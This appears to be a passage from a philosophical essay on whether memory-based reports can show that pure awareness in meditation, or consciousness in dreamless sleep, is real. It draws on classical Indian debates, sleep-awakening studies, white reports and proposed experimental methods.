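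If meditators have only the moments before and after to go on, their reports are poor evidence for what happened in between. *Is Pure Consciousness Possible?*, a post on the sceptical blog The Secular Frontier, compares the meditator to a driver who reaches the end of a motorway exit with no memory of having been conscious at the start. The driver was surely conscious, and the post concludes that nobody can check a claim to have been purely conscious, because a meditator might also have had ordinary experiences and forgotten them. This is a good objection to anyone who relies only on the moments before and after.

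Cessation, which practitioners describe as a complete gap in experience, also has experiences before and after it, yet they say they were not conscious during it. Meditators may describe pure awareness as conscious and cessation as unconscious because they retain a trace of the state itself, because the two states begin and end differently, or because their teachers taught them those labels. Thoughts may fade gradually before pure awareness, for example, and stop abruptly before cessation.

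The other answer is that the state leaves a faint trace, perhaps no more than "awake and quiet". This fits Metzinger's view that people can report only that they were awake during the purest episodes, and his proposal that the state represents the brain's own alertness. But if people remember being awake and quiet, the state was not quite empty, and premise 3 of the argument is false. Shear accepted that such experiences may have some very abstract content.

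So a defender of pure awareness can't use people's reports to show that it was both an experience and empty. If people remember only the moments before and after, pure awareness may have been empty, but the reports hardly show that it was an experience. If people remember the state itself, the reports are better evidence of an experience, but the state had some content and the brain was storing it.

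Robert Forman, a scholar of religion, had been meditating alone all morning when someone knocked at his door. He heard the knock clearly, with no sense of waking up, and knew at once that he had been awake with nothing in his mind, though he could not say for how long. His judgement depends on a memory of perhaps a second or two, which makes it better evidence than a description written years later. But to notice that he had not just woken up, he had to compare the moment of the knock with the moment before, so he must have retained something of the earlier moment.

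### "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything"

Classical Indian philosophers had a similar dispute about dreamless sleep. People often wake up and say they slept peacefully and knew nothing. Evan Thompson, in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, explains that the Yoga and Advaita Vedānta schools took this remark as evidence that people are conscious in dreamless sleep. The oldest version of this argument he knows of is in a commentary from the third or fourth century CE. Śaṅkara, the best-known Advaita philosopher, also wrote that people wake up remembering "that we slept happily and knew nothing", in a passage quoted in a 2015 post on the blog ombhurbhuva.

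The argument goes like this:

1. On waking, people know that they slept peacefully and knew nothing.
2. They know this by remembering it.
3. People can remember only what they have experienced.
4. So they experienced peace, and their own lack of knowledge, while they were asleep.

Philosophers of the Nyāya school rejected premise 2. They thought that people work out on waking that they must have known nothing, so quickly that it feels like remembering. Nyāya philosophers set out inferences in a standard form, for which their usual example was a fire on a distant hill. There is fire on the hill, because there is smoke. Wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen. So there is fire on the hill. Thompson reconstructs the inference about sleep in the same way:

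1. I knew nothing while I was in dreamless sleep.
2. This is because my senses and mind had shut down.
3. Whenever a person's senses and mind shut down, they know nothing.
4. This happens, for example, when someone faints.
5. So I knew nothing while I was in dreamless sleep.

The Advaitins replied that this reasoning is circular. They asked how the sleeper knows that their senses had shut down. If the answer is "because I knew nothing", the sleeper has assumed the conclusion. If it is "because my senses feel refreshed now", the sleeper must already have learned that refreshed senses were previously inactive, and the Advaitins thought people could learn this only by being aware of their senses while the senses were inactive.

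This sets too high a standard for inference. People can learn about sleep by watching others, who do not answer when spoken to and later say they heard nothing, and can then apply this to themselves. Someone who shut their eyes at eleven, opened them at seven and remembers nothing in between can reasonably infer that they knew nothing during that time. The Advaitins were right to add that remembering nothing does not prove that a person was unconscious, as patients on midazolam show. That makes the Nyāya conclusion less certain, but it gives no reason to think that the sleeper is remembering.

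Modern sleep research gives another reason for doubt. People with insomnia often say they were awake when researchers wake them from sleep that shows clearly on the recordings, and they tend to underestimate how long they slept. Even good sleepers can feel refreshed after a restless night. Thompson answers that the Yoga argument requires only that someone could accurately remember being dreamlessly asleep, not that every such impression is accurate. But someone can accurately remember an experience of dreamless sleep only if dreamless sleep can include experience, which is the point in dispute.

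Each side also held a theory that already implied its answer. For Nyāya, consciousness is always consciousness of some object, so a state without objects cannot be conscious. For Advaita, the self *is* consciousness, so consciousness can never be absent while the self exists. Thompson thinks Nyāya was more flexible, because it could accept that people are sometimes conscious in deep sleep if they are conscious of something.

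The Advaitins also had to explain who does the remembering. They thought that the sense of being an "I" shuts down in dreamless sleep, so nobody in that state could think "I know nothing". They answered that this sense returns on waking and becomes attached to a lingering impression of not knowing, which the person then remembers as their own. Millière and Newen's account has much the same structure, with the brain adding the self at recall to an experience that lacked it.

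Thompson suggests understanding a lingering impression as Husserl's retention, the awareness of what has just passed, rather than as recollection. This makes the Advaita claim more plausible, but retention lasts a few seconds at most. It could show that someone was aware just before or during waking, but not whether they were aware earlier in the night. Thompson accepts that such a memory would not prove that consciousness continued all night.

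Yoga and Advaita philosophers also disagreed about memory in dreamless sleep. Advaitins thought that the mind stops working entirely, while Yoga philosophers thought that it goes on forming memories below the level of awareness. Brain research favours the Yoga view, because the sleeping brain strengthens new memories and combines them with older ones. But this process mostly works on what people learned while awake, so it does not show that the brain in deep sleep can store a new experience of being asleep.

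### Waking people up to ask

Sleep researchers can shorten the gap between sleep and report by waking people and questioning them immediately. Valli, Radek and colleagues did this with 37 healthy young men in Finland in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2023). The men stayed awake for 30 hours and then slept in a brain scanner. The researchers woke them from non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages and which people used to think was mostly dreamless, and asked what they had dreamed, heard or felt. They asked anyone who said "nothing" whether he was certain.

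In 47 of the 73 interviews (64.4%), the men described experiences. About half of these included dreams unrelated to the laboratory, and almost four-fifths included something from the research setting. The men hardly ever described events that had actually happened around them while they slept. Earlier studies had found a lower average rate, with people recalling dreams after about 43% of awakenings from non-REM sleep. The figure depends heavily on what researchers count as a dream and when they wake people.

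These results are evidence against the idea that consciousness disappears whenever people leave REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. But they give Advaita little support, because the men described experiences *of* something, and Nyāya could accept such experiences.

Reports without content, which Valli and colleagues call "white reports", are more relevant. In these, someone wakes with a strong impression of having experienced something but can't say what. When Francesca Siclari and colleagues woke sleepers repeatedly, as many as a third of the answers were white reports. The usual explanation is that people had a dream and forgot what it was about. Most people have felt a dream slip away as they woke up, so this must explain some white reports. But others may be accurate reports from sleepers who were conscious without any images, thoughts or sensations, and so had nothing to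 describe.

Evan Thompson told the news site Quartz that consciousness in dreamless sleep might be just a sense of being asleep with some sense of time passing, and that it might also include fleeting thoughts that memory doesn't really preserve. Either could lead to a white report, because both leave the person with an impression of having been conscious and nothing to describe.

Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016), in *Does consciousness disappear in dreamless sleep?*, argue that a range of experiences can occur in every stage of sleep, and that some of them are not dreams. On their view, researchers can rule this out only by defining dreamless sleep as unconscious. They recommend studying sleep disorders and people who misjudge whether they were asleep. Insomnia patients who say "I was awake" may be less mistaken than they seem, because they may be reporting a real experience during sleep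 but calling it wakefulness.

A few people say that they knew they were asleep while having no dream. Adriana Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who reported something like this, and found that 12 of the experiences shared a phase that people described as "nothingness". During this phase they saw nothing and felt no body, but they still felt that they were somewhere. Being somewhere implies a place and someone in it, so these are not quite reports of awareness without self or space. The people also reported being aware of the state as it unfolded, so they had at least one thought-like awareness that their brains could store.

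### What people expect to remember

What people have learned to expect may influence their reports of pure awareness. In 1978 the philosopher of religion Steven Katz argued that a person's existing concepts and beliefs shape every mystical experience they have. On his view, Jewish and Hindu mystics have different experiences because of their training, rather than the same experience described in different words. If he is right, years of practice aimed at reaching "pure" awareness also shape that experience.

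Forman replied that there is at least one exception, which he called the pure consciousness event and defined as "a wakeful but contentless (non-intentional) consciousness". He pointed out that people have reported it in virtually every religious tradition, although their teachings differ greatly. He also thought that meditation works by getting people to let go of their concepts, which then cannot be producing the experience. Belief also cannot make two experiences differ in content if neither has any.

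Forman's reply is reasonable as a claim about the experience, but less so as a claim about reports of it. Even if pure awareness contained no concepts, people use concepts to remember and describe it. On Millière and Newen's account, the brain fills out the gist of any event with general knowledge, which for a Buddhist would include Buddhist teachings about meditation. So even if Katz is wrong that concepts shape the experience itself, he could be right that they shape how people remember it.

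The descriptions support both men to some extent. Metzinger found that being awake is by far the most common feature in descriptions of pure consciousness, as Forman would expect. But radiance or "clear light" is common in Tibetan Buddhist texts and infrequent in Western reports. Either Tibetan practice produces a different experience, or practitioners add the light when they describe it, perhaps as a metaphor for feeling wide awake.

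Belief is less uniform among today's meditators than it was in a medieval monastery. In his 2024 book, Metzinger reports that 45.6% of the people in his survey meditated in a secular setting and called themselves spiritual but not religious, or spiritual but unaffiliated. He considers it an open question whether their experiences differ systematically from those of religious meditators. Comparing the two groups would help, but even secular meditators learn from teachers and books to expect silence and emptiness, so similar reports could come from similar expectations.

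White reports, in which sleepers say they experienced something but can't say what, avoid most of this problem. Valli and colleagues recruited healthy young men without requiring any interest in meditation, and sleepers who give white reports are not repeating a teaching about emptiness. Unfortunately, the people with the fewest expectations also give the vaguest descriptions, whereas a meditator can say that awareness was clear, still and without a centre.

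### Relying less on memory

Every method relies on some memory, because time always passes between the state and the person's response. But researchers can shorten how long the person has to remember the state and reduce how much they have to reconstruct.

| Method | Memory the person still needs | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire months or years later | Lasting episodic memory | Whether the state was empty or the person has forgotten its content, and how much they have rebuilt from belief |
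| Detailed interview about one occasion | Lasting episodic memory, with help in retrieving it | Whether there was content that the person never stored |
| Question at once, on waking or after a knock | A trace that lasts a few seconds | Whether there was content that disappeared before the question |
| Signal that the person sends during the state | Memory of the instruction, and working memory to carry it out | Whether the person was still in the state while signalling |

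Millière and Newen recommend interviews in which a trained interviewer takes someone back through one particular experience without suggesting what it was like. This makes people less likely to describe what such experiences are supposed to be like in general. Interviews cannot recover anything that the brain failed to store, so they help more against Katz's worry than against the worry about forgetting.

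Asking people about an experience immediately helps limit forgetting. Valli and colleagues also gave the men anaesthetics, and the men described experiences in 69.7% of the 76 interviews after a period of unresponsiveness. Surgical patients interviewed straight after general anaesthesia report dreams only 22% to 28% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because surgical patients receive more drugs and the experimenters asked about any experience, including memories of the laboratory. The difference does show how much reports can depend on the setting and the question. Meditators asked only "Did you have any thoughts?" might give a different impression from those who could also mention sounds, moods and a vague feeling of sitting there.

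Signals have been most successful with lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming. Before sleeping, they agree with researchers on a pattern of eye movements, such as left-right-left-right. Sleeping people can still move their eyes, and recordings show that the dreamers are asleep when they make the signal. This is strong evidence that they were conscious at that moment, and it does not depend on what they remember in the morning.

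A signal from pure awareness would be harder to interpret. To send it, a person has to remember the instruction, recognise that they are in the right state and decide to move, which involves a thought, an intention and probably some sense of themselves as the one who has to act. The signal may therefore show that the state has just ended, much as James thought that saying "I feel tired" already changes the tiredness. It would still help researchers find the right few seconds in a brain recording. If the person does not signal, they may have been unconscious, or too absorbed to think of signalling.

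An outside interruption, like the knock at Forman's door, avoids that problem because the meditator does not have to watch for the right moment. Researchers could sound a bell at unpredictable times and ask some meditators immediately what had been in their minds, and others ten minutes later. If only those asked immediately described faint thoughts, forgetting would be part of why the state seems empty in memory. If neither group described any, either there had been no thoughts or they had vanished before anyone could ask about them.
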